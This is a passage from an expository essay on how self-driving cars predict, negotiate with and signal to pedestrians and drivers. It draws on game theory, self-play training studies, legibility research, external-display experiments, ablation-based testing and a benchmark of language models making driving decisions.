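They did not test how this would affect a particular car, and a car that replans many times a second can recover from a lot of wrong predictions. But nobody had made this check before. Earlier studies had tested such cars against simulated drivers or against people at a screen who saw the road from above, and who may well respond differently when a car cuts in because they can't be hurt.

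The car in the merging example can protect itself by preparing for the driver to do nothing. If it detects after one second that she isn't braking, and then accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by 6 m in total and she never reaches the car. This works only if the road ahead is clear, so the car should not pull in otherwise. The car can still use the reaction model to decide whether a merge is worth trying, as long as it has a way out that doesn't depend on her. Likewise, inching forward at an intersection is acceptable as long as the car can still stop before it enters anyone's path.

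### A game of chicken

A car and a pedestrian arrive at the same narrow spot together, and no rule settles who goes first. Each must choose to go or wait without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the seconds lost by each, with the car's listed first.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | C, C | 0, 3 |
| Car waits | 3, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whoever waits while the other goes loses 3 seconds. If both wait, each loses 4, because they still have to sort out who goes. C is the loss from a collision, for now 399 seconds. That is far too low, since it means people would rather be hit than lose seven minutes, but it keeps the numbers readable.

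Game theorists call this "chicken". It has two obvious stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which one party goes and the other waits. There is also a third, in which each goes at random with some probability q. For this to be stable, neither party can gain by changing, so going and waiting must cost the same on average. Going costs qC. Waiting costs 3q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − q. The two are equal when

q = 4 / (C + 1)

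With C at 399, q is 1%, so both parties wait in about 98% of encounters and collide in one in 10,000. Each loses about 4 seconds on average, compared with a combined loss of only 3 seconds in the other two equilibria. A car with 200 such encounters a day would hit somebody about every 50 days. A more realistic C makes collisions much rarer, but then both parties wait practically every time.

People on real streets mostly avoid this because they can see who arrived first or who has started to slow down, and any visible difference can decide who goes. The game is more useful for showing what happens when one side's behaviour becomes predictable.

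Suppose the car always waits. The pedestrian loses nothing by going now and 4 seconds by waiting, so her best reply is always to go. Having the car go occasionally doesn't help much. As long as it goes in fewer than 1% of encounters, she still does better on average by going every time, and each time the car goes too, they collide.

For a single encounter this is a good outcome, since nobody is hurt and only the car waits. It becomes a problem when there are many pedestrians. If they arrive at random and the car needs a clear gap of 4 seconds, its average wait is 2 seconds when one person arrives every five seconds, 9 seconds when one arrives every two seconds, and 50 seconds when one arrives every second. Human drivers on the same street get through sooner, because some pedestrians aren't sure the driver will stop and so hold back.

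### Do people take advantage?

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to predict how driverless cars would affect whole towns, before there were many such cars to observe. If the cars always avoid risk, pedestrians can cross in front of them with impunity. That might make city centres much more pleasant to walk in, but it would also slow the cars, and fewer people might want to use them.

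In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) extended the game to several moves, with both parties approaching the same point and choosing at each step whether to slow down. They also concluded that a car known to yield every time will make little or no progress, so it needs a small probability of not yielding. Camara's group then ran experiments to measure how people value time against the risk of a collision. Participants who crossed in front of a driverless car in virtual reality were more cautious than people in the group's earlier laboratory games, and in some scenarios most of them did not expect the car to stop. So people who meet a driverless car for the first time don't automatically act as if it will always yield, though they might learn to.

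Better evidence that people treat machines differently comes from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus and colleagues, 2021). In nine experiments, people played short games for money, including Chicken, with either another person or an AI system. They expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would, but they cooperated less in return. A later study by Karpus and colleagues found the same difference among American participants but not among Japanese participants, which suggests that it depends partly on custom. Players also risked only a little money, so these games are better evidence of whether people feel bad about exploiting a machine than of whether they would risk being hit by a car.

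There is less evidence from real streets. A customer worked out that Trautman's cafeteria robot was turning on the spot to look for a free path, and he moved around with it to stay in front. Researchers named this the "robot dance". Such games would be a nuisance on a main road.

Waymo has changed how its cars drive. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) describes cars that start rolling when a pedestrian has nearly cleared the crossing, as impatient human drivers do, although this is technically against the rules. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, says it has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He says this is necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars which are too passive become disruptive.

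This fits the prediction that a car that always yields gets stuck. But a passive car can also get stuck behind a delivery van or at a busy junction without anyone exploiting it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars on the same streets, and check whether the difference grows as people get used to driverless cars.

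### Insist or yield?

Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, calls the change bizarre for a company whose cars had such a good safety record. That complaint would be fair if the cars really played chicken with pedestrians. A threat deters only people who notice it and care, and the pedestrians hit would mostly be people who don't, such as a child chasing a ball or a man reading a message. They weren't exploiting the car's caution, and no probability of being hit would have made them wait. Deliberately keeping even a small chance of a collision is unacceptable for a car that is supposed never to cause one.

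Camara and Fox have suggested a milder threat, in which the car makes people uncomfortable by coming close enough to intrude on their personal space. If this discomfort is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 10 seconds, then C = 10 and the formula gives 4/11, so the car would have to press forward in more than a third of encounters before she did better by waiting. That would frighten many people who had no wish to exploit the car.

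But always yielding also carries risks. If a car stops for everyone near a kerb, drivers behind it may overtake it or run into it. Pedestrians who have learned that every driverless car stops may also step out when one can't. The standing robot in the cafeteria didn't have these problems because there was no fast traffic behind it.

Most of the disagreement goes away if we separate stopping for people in the car's path from waiting for people beside it. The car should always stop for someone in its path if it physically can. Waiting for people beside it is a matter of taking turns, and there the car can be about as firm as a considerate driver without changing its safety margins.

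Waymo's rolling start is an example. Suppose a man has walked 1 m past the edge of the car's path when the car sets off. If he turned round at once and walked back at 1.5 m/s, he would reach the path in 0.67 seconds. The strict limit requires the car to be stationary by the time he arrives. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and full braking at 8 m/s², that limit is 2.9 m/s. A car pulling away at 2 m/s² would have reached only 1.3 m/s by then, so the manoeuvre can be rude, and perhaps illegal, without being unsafe. It would be different if the car set off while he was still in front of it and relied on him to hurry.

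A pedestrian who knows that the car will always stop for her can still exploit it, and software can't do much about this. This may not matter on most streets, because many people wait their turn out of politeness or habit, and stepping in front of a moving car is unpleasant even if you are sure it will stop. If so many people cross that the car can't get through, a town can put in a traffic light, as it does for human drivers, or the car can take another route.

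### How many steps of reasoning?

If the pedestrian's choice depends on what she expects the car to do, and the car's choice depends on what it predicts she expects, the designer has to decide how many steps of this reasoning the car should follow. In the game of chicken, thinking further ahead doesn't settle who goes. If each party assumes the other will wait, both go. If each thinks one step further and foresees that the other will go, both wait. After another step, both go again. They need some visible difference between them to settle who goes first, and a car can create one by slowing early.

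In other games, extra steps of reasoning do help, up to a point. In *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents competing in simple games. Agents with first-order theory of mind, which considered what their opponent was trying to do, beat agents that only tracked its past behaviour. Second-order agents, which also considered what the opponent thought about them, did better still, but going beyond second order added little.

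The simulations were of contests, whereas road users mostly share the goal of not colliding, but the limit is still a useful guide. When the woman at the kerb thinks the car has noticed her, her belief is about what the car has perceived, so representing it is already second-order reasoning. The simulations give a designer no reason to go beyond that.

In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*, Markkula and colleagues (2023) modeled human drivers and pedestrians by combining existing theories from different parts of psychology. The simulated road users perceive each other's position and speed imperfectly, estimate whether the other intends to go first, evaluate how each of their own options would turn out, and act once the evidence for one option is strong enough. The researchers then removed these parts in various combinations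 to see which were necessary.

Unlike the simpler versions, the full model reproduced details of real encounters at crossings, such as drivers who stop well short of the pedestrian they are giving way to and pedestrians who hesitate even after a car has begun to yield. The model also predicted who would go first in recordings that the researchers had not used to build it.

This is the best evidence so far that people on the road reason about each other's intentions, which counting gestures and glances could not establish. Other models might fit the same data, and the theory of mind in this one is only a running estimate of whether the other party means to go or give way. The model also describes how people behave, including their hesitations, and a car may be able to take part in these encounters without working the way people do.

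### Cars that learn from copies of themselves

In *self-play*, a program learns by trial and error against copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used it at Apple to train a driving policy, a network that turns what a car observes into steering and speed (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, and it covered 1.6 billion km without any recordings of human driving.

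Each simulated road user earned rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for things like collisions and running red lights. The size of these rewards and penalties varied at random, so most of the traffic was reasonably careful, but some drivers were inclined to run red lights and a few were willing to drive against the flow. The network received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations or driving style. It also had no memory, so it could not accumulate information about a particular driver over several seconds.

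It nevertheless learned to interact. It merged from several lanes into one and got through junctions that had no traffic lights. When turning left across an oncoming car, it went if the car gave way and waited if it didn't. It beat specialised planners on three established driving benchmarks. In one of them it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it had caused and could have avoided five of these. In simulated traffic made up entirely of careful copies of itself, it drove over 3 million km between incidents.

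So a machine can learn to negotiate without a built-in model of minds. The network may have learned to represent something like goals or reactions, as the demon problem would lead us to expect, but the designers did not have to specify them. In terms of the five depths, this is good evidence that a designer can get a useful reaction model from practice alone. It is weaker evidence about people, because the network practised only with itself.

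Copies trained together can develop customs that no human follows. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a much smaller network in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car coming from a side road with a give-way line. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from the network changed the outcome of only one encounter.

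Two copies of the network can share the road safely on these terms, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first and would not be ready for a car that pulled out and relied on her to brake. Sisask and colleagues list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation as one of the network's faults. The network was also inconsistent with pedestrians. It stopped for someone waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of trials, and in 15% of trials where someone was already crossing, it drove over the crosswalk in front of them. The pedestrians in its training had followed fixed paths, so its training included none who reacted to it.

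Researchers can test for customs that belong to one network by making it drive with networks trained separately. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) did this with policies from separate training runs, and the advantages of the training method persisted, which rules out agreements private to one run. But all the policies may still share a habit that people don't have, such as driving as fast as possible, because they learned from the same rewards.

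A little human data seems to correct much of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty that grew as its choices became less like the first network's. The second network and an ordinary self-play network each drove through 10,000 new scenarios in which everyone else replayed recorded human movements.

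| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a collision the car caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Collisions with copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Adding human data to self-play also made collisions less severe. About 2% of the collisions the car caused involved a change of speed above 15 mph, compared with 23% for self-play alone. The car left more space, cut in less and gave way more often at intersections. A network trained to imitate the full 52 days of recorded driving still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios. The car therefore needed both extensive self-play and a small sample of human driving.

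In the 200 hardest interactions, the collision rate with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of those collisions may have been nearly impossible to avoid, because the recorded drivers could not react and sometimes cut straight in front of the car. As in other tests with replayed traffic, a low rate doesn't show how real people would respond to the car.

Self-play also leaves out people who misjudge what a driverless car will do. A simulated road user may fail to see the car, or may care little about hitting it, but it learns about driverless cars only by meeting copies of itself. A simulated pedestrian never steps into the road because the last driverless taxi stopped for it, or because it thinks a car slowing for traffic ahead is letting it cross. A designer who wants the car to cope with people who do this has to add them to the training deliberately and decide what they believe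 about the car.

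## Make the machine's own intentions readable

A designer can have a car move in ways that show what it is about to do, to try to reduce people's mistakes about it rather than teach the car to expect them. The car could then need less insight into people, since it has less reason to model the beliefs of someone who predicts it correctly.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to conflate. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. It is *legible* if it lets the observer work out the goal quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles standing close together. The predictable movement is a straight line, but for most of the way that line could lead to either bottle. Swinging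 out to the right makes the goal clear sooner, though an observer wouldn't expect the detour.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer works backwards from movement to goal, much as a car's software might do with a pedestrian:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

The extra cost is how much more the robot will have spent, if it is heading for that goal, than if it had taken the best route from the start. Legibility is then the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement:

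legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on. One simple choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

To apply this to braking, suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and will stop 30 m further on, just short of the woman at the kerb. It can brake at once at 1.7 m/s², or hold its speed for 1.75 seconds and then brake at 4 m/s². The woman is wondering whether it will stop or keep going. A car that meant to keep going would lose time by braking, and more time getting back up to speed (at 2 m/s², say). If she starts out thinking the two equally likely, and each lost second counts for as much as it did in the earlier example of inverse planning (β = 1.73), her estimate that the car will stop develops like this:

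| Time | Car brakes at once | Car brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 57% | 50% |
| 2 s | 74% | 52% |
| 3 s | 92% | 84% |

With T at 4 seconds, these three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, so legibility is 0.68 for early braking and 0.56 for late braking. Early braking may also save the car time. If the woman sets off after two seconds and takes 2.3 seconds to cross the car's path, she will be out of the way while the car is still rolling at nearly 3 m/s, so it never has to stop.

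By the same formula, a car that immediately braked at 4 m/s² would be even more legible, with an estimate of 74% after one second. But if it kept braking that hard, it would stop 17.5 m short of the planned stopping point, and she might reasonably conclude that it had broken down or was stopping for something else. The estimate doesn't reflect this because the formula covers only the goals on its list.

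Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem with a simulated robot. They showed 297 people paths that swung out by different amounts. Exaggeration helped up to a point, then brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far legible motion may depart from the predictable path.

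The method also needs a good account of what people expect. In another experiment, viewers stopped a video as soon as they knew which object a character was reaching for. Legible movements scored 6.75 for speed and accuracy, predictable ones scored 5.73, and random guessing would score 2.5. But for a two-armed robot called HERB, people did not find the straight reach any closer to what they expected. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each described a different path and gave a different reason. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

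Cars have an advantage here because most people have watched them brake since childhood. Harkin's *Interaction at Intersections* recommends that automated cars drive like good human drivers, because people already know how to interpret that behavior.

### Braking as a message

Harkin's thesis covers two laboratory experiments and a field study of cars turning across the path of pedestrians and cyclists. People behaved more confidently and felt safer when the car braked early and continuously, and were more cautious when it moved abruptly. But a car has to slow down for a turn anyway, so its braking may not mean it is giving way. In the formula, the turn gives the observer a third goal to consider, and slowing down fits that goal as well as it fits yielding. A designer could have the car slow down sooner than the turn requires, or stop visibly short of the crossing.

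People tend to interpret a car's movements as responses to them. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues had 22 people cross a virtual street in front of cars that moved in 15 different ways. Some cars slowed sharply and then rolled on at walking pace. Others broke the usual conventions, such as by lurching forward whenever the participant looked at them. Participants mostly took both kinds of movement as reactions to their presence, far more than when a car held its speed, and the unconventional cars surprised them most. One participant, after a car accelerated into their path, decided that it must originally have been stopping for something else.

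Some movements are too slight to work as messages. In a driving-simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, summarised by Lee and Domeyer, an automated car braked briefly to signal its intention to drivers who were deciding whether to overtake. The braking had no detectable effect on which gaps the drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, perhaps because they couldn't perceive it in the simulator. A car doing 80 km/h that brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second loses less than 5% of its speed, which would be hard to notice from a distance even on a real road.

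Some pedestrians wait for a car to stop completely, even when it is obviously braking. Merat, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?*, describe a virtual-reality experiment in which people could cross in front of a car that was going to slow down. Of the crossings, 51% began before the car started braking, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. Nearly two thirds of those who hadn't set off before the braking therefore waited until the car had stopped. A car's planner should allow for often having to stop completely before people will cross.

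Another advantage of early braking over other signals is that it helps even if the woman never looks up. After two seconds, the car that braked at once has slowed to 6.7 m/s, while the one that braked late is still going 9 m/s. Early braking can still mislead her when the car is slowing for a turn or a queue, so it cannot replace the safety margins.

### Cars with hidden drivers

If people rely on a car's movement to judge what it will do, a missing driver should make little difference to them. Researchers have tested this by disguising the driver as a car seat. In the original study, *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) had the disguised driver steer with the bottom of the wheel, and they added dummy sensors and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". They filmed 67 people who met the car at a car-park exit or a traffic circle on the Stanford campus.

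Of the 30 people interviewed, 24 had noticed that there was no driver and 26 thought that the car was driving itself. Most people still crossed normally. Only two clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when it sometimes came to a full stop and then briefly started again just as someone was about to cross. Others that day hesitated, slowed down and looked for a driver.

The study did not test the same car with a visible driver for comparison, and people on a campus in Silicon Valley may be unusually relaxed about automation. The stickers and sensors also showed that the car was supposed to be self-driving. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary grey Toyota without such markings. In Delft, 37 people cycled past it repeatedly, and half the time the driver was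 disguised in a seat costume. After four rides without any hint, 11 of them (30%) mentioned that the driver had been missing. More had probably noticed, because the interviewers asked open questions and some cyclists may not have thought it worth mentioning.

The researchers then told the cyclists to look for a driver, and the cyclists were right on 127 of 136 passes, or 93%. (Lee and Domeyer give this figure as 98%.) But they also spent 45% of the last ten seconds looking at the car, up from 27%, and slowed down slightly more as they passed. A cyclist who is checking for a driver has less attention left for the rest of the road.

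For *Predictors of cyclists' and pedestrians' behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles*, Harkin and colleagues (2025) hid the driver of a car that turned across people's path at a junction with traffic lights in Munich. According to Lee and Domeyer, only 18.7% of people identified the car as automated. People nevertheless started crossing sooner when the car seemed driverless, and turned their heads towards it more often, without reporting that they felt less safe. Perhaps some of them noticed something odd about the driver's seat without concluding that the car was driving itself. The way the car moved was particularly decisive for their behaviour. In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, a Dutch study with 130 people, Li, Currano and colleagues also found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around a car with a hidden driver.

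Study results seem to depend partly on what participants have been told. In Mohammad's simulator study, drivers responded the same way to a car labelled automated and one labelled human-driven when both moved identically. Lee and Domeyer relay that study's observation that researchers tend to find differences in behaviour when they tell participants about automated vehicles beforehand, and often find none when they don't. So designers can't assume people will keep treating a driverless car like any other once they learn to recognise it.

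### What an external display adds

An *external display*, often called an eHMI in the literature, is a set of lights, text or symbols on a vehicle that shows people outside what it is doing. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues, 2018) lists several early concepts. In 2015 Mercedes showed a car that projected a zebra crossing onto the road and sounded a signal to walk, and Nissan showed one with the words "after you" in its windscreen.

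Their own experiment supports the idea. In a parking lot, 24 pedestrians felt significantly less safe with an apparently automated car that had no display than with either a conventional car or an automated one with a display. However, the pedestrians had taken a short course on what the lights meant, which a passer-by would not have done. Merat and colleagues also report interviews with 664 people in Greece, France and Switzerland who had met slow driverless vehicles. These people most wanted a message that the vehicle had detected them.

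Displays affect behaviour as well as feelings. In virtual-reality experiments by Merat's group, people started crossing sooner when an automated car used lights to communicate, and the design made little difference. In an online survey with pictures by Brill and colleagues, displays made pedestrians more willing to cross, though cyclists only felt more secure.

Starting to cross sooner helps only if the car is giving way. In a virtual-reality study by Lau and colleagues (2024), which Lee and Domeyer summarise, cars had either no display, a static one that showed only that the car was automated, or a dynamic one that also signalled yielding. DLR's *Study in the Hi-Drive project* (2025) describes displays like these, using a light strip below the windscreen that stays on to show automated driving and pulses when the vehicle is going to give way. People crossed earliest with the dynamic display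 and trusted the car most. But when the display signalled yielding and the car didn't yield, 3 of 31 people crossed unsafely, while nobody did so in front of a non-yielding car with a static display or none.

Only three people crossed unsafely, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. But if displays made no difference, and each unsafe crossing was equally likely under any of the three conditions, the chance of all three happening under the dynamic display would be only about 1 in 27. It also makes sense that a false signal would have this effect, because real pedestrians, like Markkula's simulated road users, seem to act once they have enough evidence. According to the engineering institution IET, pedestrians treat headlight flashes as evidence, along with a car's distance, speed and braking, and a display would add to it.

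Suppose the woman has learned that the light comes on for 95% of cars that stop for her and 5% of those that don't. When she sees it, the odds that the car will stop rise 19-fold, so an estimate of 50% becomes 95%. If she needs to be 90% sure before she crosses, she sets off at once, before the car has done anything. If the light is wrong, she can't tell from the car's movement for the first 1.75 seconds, because a car that isn't going to stop looks just like one that will brake late. By then it is only 12.5 m from where it should have stopped.

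This is a strong reason to settle the car's motion before considering a display. If every car of a given make brakes early when it gives way, the woman can also tell that a car holding its speed is not giving way, and she has some reason to doubt a light that contradicts this.

The guidance from the International Organization for Standardization takes a similar line. According to Lee and Domeyer, ISO/PAS 23735:2025 and an earlier technical report from 2018 advise that any external display should:

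- match the vehicle's motion and never contradict it
- give no advice to other road users
- use as few messages as possible, three at most

The documents take no position on whether vehicles need displays. The ban on advice would rightly rule out the Mercedes zebra crossing, because a car can signal to a pedestrian that it is stopping but usually can't guarantee that a motorcyclist in the next lane will stop too.

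Designers can keep a display consistent with the car's motion by switching on the yielding light only once the car has begun to brake and can stop comfortably. The light is then much less likely to be false, but people also learn less from it, because they may already see the car slowing. A display is most informative before the car has visibly slowed, when the car's plan may still change. I think this limits how much displays can contribute to safety, though a light may still be useful at night or where a car could be slowing for several reasons.

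Timing matters for displays as well as for braking. In a test with a real vehicle, Lau, Nguyen and colleagues found that people trusted a car with a dynamic display more, and thought its behaviour safer, when it yielded early than when it yielded late, so the display didn't make up for late braking. Gwak and colleagues, again in Lee and Domeyer's summary, tested displays on automated lorries joining a motorway in convoy, using a driving simulator. When the display came on at the start of the merge, other drivers found it harder to avoid the lorries and changed lanes more abruptly. When it came on 300 m earlier (about 13 seconds at 80 km/h), avoiding them became easier, with no loss of safety.

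Berge and colleagues reported that few manufacturers of automated vehicles had adopted external displays. Most of the cyclists they interviewed wanted some way to tell an automated car from an ordinary one, and a simple status light would let them do so without looking for a driver. But people could also use the light to identify cars that are likely to give way to anyone, which would make those cars easier to exploit.

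### Who is looking, and what will they infer?

The car can brake early without a model of what this particular woman is thinking. It has to detect her and decide to let her go first, but the designer can work out beforehand how people usually interpret braking and build this into the way the car slows for everyone.

A message such as "I have seen you" demands much more of the car. Suppose a man is standing two metres from the woman, behind a parked van, and the car has detected only her. Both see the light come on, and he has as much reason as she does to think it is meant for him. The car could avoid misleading him only if it had detected him. Merat's group has tried lamps aimed in one direction, but these work only if no undetected person is standing in the beam. A light that signals only that the car is braking avoids the problem, because that message is true for both of them.

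Several people can also draw different conclusions from the same movement. Dragan and Srinivasa found that when a robot is heading for the middle one of three goals, the most legible path is the direct one, because a swing to either side would suggest a different goal. Similarly, if a car stopping for the second of three pedestrians brakes early enough to reassure her, the pedestrian nearest to the car may think it is stopping for him. Unless the car can stop short of all three, it needs a model of how each of them will react and a safe fallback if one of them misreads it.

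Pedestrians have to be looking towards a car to see its signal. Merat and colleagues report that only 72% of pedestrians did so as they crossed at the European crossings where explicit signals were rare, so more than a quarter would have missed a light that came on at that point. Before a car relies on a signal, for example when it is about to move again in front of a hesitant pedestrian, it has to check that her head is turned towards it and that nothing blocks her view. This check establishes only that she could have seen the signal. How she interpreted it becomes clear when she moves, and until then the car should be able to stop.

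## Test whether the machine understands people well enough

Once a car has safety margins, forecasts of people's movements, a planner that allows for their reactions, and braking that people can easily interpret, an assessor has to judge whether it is ready for a particular city. The assessor needs to count the car's failures and also learn which parts of its modelling prevent failures, since every extra model of people is one more thing that can be wrong.

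### List the encounters

Testing starts with a list of the encounters the car will meet. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo makes this list. Its engineers collect situations from human crashes and near-crashes, the company's own test driving, and what experts know about the car and the area. They group these by type of conflict and by who else is involved, so that a good average can't hide poor results with cyclists, for example. They don't weight situations by how often they occur, so the results can't give a crash rate.

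In all of these tests, somebody else does something surprising and the car has to respond. Waymo uses other methods alongside this one, but a designer who copied only this list would miss the conflicts that a car starts itself, such as when it slows for a turn and a pedestrian thinks it is stopping for her. The list also needs encounters where nothing surprising happens and two parties have to settle who goes first. Observations from the streets where the car will drive are the best source for these encounters. At the Leeds intersection, the list should include many pedestrians who never stop walking.

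### Let the simulated people react

Replayed recordings can't test how a car and a pedestrian settle who goes first, because the recorded pedestrian doesn't react to the car being tested. In one recording, a woman waits at the kerb while a car drives past. If the tested car slows down to let her cross, she stays where she is, and the car seems to dither. In another recording, the driver stopped and the woman crossed. If the tested car holds its speed, she walks into it, although a real woman would probably have seen it coming and waited.

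Kumar (2026), in *Self-Driving Negotiator*, adds that some information appears only if the car acts to reveal it. A driver who is willing to give way may look just like one who isn't until the car gets close. What the car should do in the third second therefore depends on what it did in the first two, and no fixed set of questions and answers can capture that.

Simulated people can follow scripts, imitate recordings or run on a psychological model like the one Markkula and colleagues built. The assessor should not use the same model of people as the car's planner, because a planner designed on the assumption that drivers will brake whenever it cuts in will do very well in a simulation where they always brake. The assessor should also compare the simulated people with real ones from the same streets, for example by checking how many in each group keep walking when a car slows.

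### Remove one depth at a time

The assessor runs the complete car through every encounter many times, then repeats the runs with one depth of modelling switched off. The assessor compares how often the car hits someone or breaks its safety margins, and how much time it loses. If collisions increase without that depth, it was making the car safer. If only the delays grow, it was helping the car make progress. If collisions become rarer, it was making the car less safe.

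Suppose a car passes people at the kerb at up to 40 km/h if it predicts they will probably wait, and at 20 km/h otherwise. Without goal inference, it would have to pass everyone at 20 km/h. Over 30 m, this would take 2.7 seconds longer for each person it could have passed at 40 km/h, and would make nobody less safe. Without the bounds on its speed, the car might pass at any speed its prediction seemed to justify, and it would hit some of the people whose intentions it misjudged.

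A removal shows a difference only if the simulation includes people for whom the missing depth matters:

| Depth removed | Who the simulation must include |
|---|---|
| Bounds | Someone standing still who suddenly runs, which the forecast treats as almost impossible |
| Motion forecast | People who cross at different steady speeds |
| Goal inference | Two people at the same spot on the kerb, one waiting for a bus and one about to cross |
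| Reaction model | Drivers who make room only once the car starts to move |
| Belief model | Someone who steps out because she wrongly thinks the car is stopping for her |

Engineers will have tuned the rest of the software to work with the part they removed, so they should retune it before comparing the two versions. They should also try removing parts in pairs, because one part can compensate for the loss of another.

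The test is harder to run on a car that uses a single network for everything from camera images to steering, since it has no separate goal inference to switch off. An assessor can still withhold information, for example by training a second network on images with pedestrians' heads blurred and checking which encounters turn out differently. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an October paper in which Japan raises a related concern about single-network cars, that it is difficult to see how they reach decisions and to find the cause of an accident.

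*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked example of removal, using a simulated human driver instead of a car. The model generates many possible paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that obey traffic rules, until the vehicle breaks one. It keeps a running total of how badly the driver's current plan seems likely to turn out, which the researchers call surprise. When the total passes a threshold, the model picks a new combination of braking and steering.

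In one of the study's scenarios, a car turns right at a red light into the driver's path without slowing down. Human drivers often hit it, and so did the complete model. Without the expectation that others obey the rules, the model responded sooner and avoided nearly every collision. But this version was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it had to plan for everything another vehicle could physically do. Expecting others to obey the rules therefore helped the model make progress but made it less safe at this junction.

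The same removal made collisions more common in a scenario where an oncoming car strays partway into the driver's lane. Removing the gradual build-up of surprise also had mixed effects. The model reacted at once and avoided all the collisions with the turning car, but when the oncoming car strayed into its lane, the model usually braked to a halt and could no longer steer out of the way. Averaging over the scenarios would hide this difference, so assessors should report the results for each one separately.

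### A negotiation test for language models

Kumar's benchmark is a small test in which the other party does react. Every half second of simulated time, a language model reads a description of positions, speeds and recent movements, then chooses an acceleration and a manoeuvre such as going or yielding. The other road user has a hidden disposition, which the program picks at the start of each episode and leaves out of the description:

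- At a T-junction, another car will either drive through or brake to let the model's car go.
- At a crossing, a pedestrian will either cross or lurch towards the road and stop short.
- Where the model's car has to merge, a car already in the lane will either make room or close the gap.

Kumar's rules for accepting a scenario are worth copying. A scripted "expert" must succeed in at least 70% of episodes, to show that the task is possible. It must also beat every constant policy, such as always going or always stopping, so that a model can't do well while ignoring the other party. Kumar dropped several other scenarios, including a four-way stop, because they were too easy to game or to grade. An early version gave credit for words like "safe" and "yield" in a model's reasoning, but the final score depends only on what the car did.

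The table shows how often each policy reached its goal without a collision, over 200 episodes of each scenario:

| | T-junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 71% | 50% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 49% | 56% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 44% | 50% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 17% | 52% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 62% | 39% | 47% |
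| Always go | 49% | 61% | 64% | 58% |
| Scripted expert | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best average, 68%, is only ten points above that of a car that always goes, and every model did worse than that car on the merge. In another set of results, though, the expert succeeded in only 89% of the T-junction episodes and collided in the rest, so the best models may already match it there.

These success rates treat a collision and a failure to get across as equally bad. DeepSeek succeeded in only 17% of episodes with the pedestrian, but 65% ran out of time, so at most 18% can have ended in a collision. The car that always went hit the pedestrian in 39% of episodes, so it was more dangerous than DeepSeek in this test despite scoring 61%.

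At the T-junction, Mistral's model often chose correctly but failed to complete the manoeuvre. It made the right choice for the other driver's disposition 92% of the time but succeeded in only 58% of episodes.

Kumar first tried to make the scenarios harder by adding random errors to the cues. DeepSeek's score didn't change, because independent errors average out over repeated observations. The average of nine readings typically has a third of the error of a single reading.

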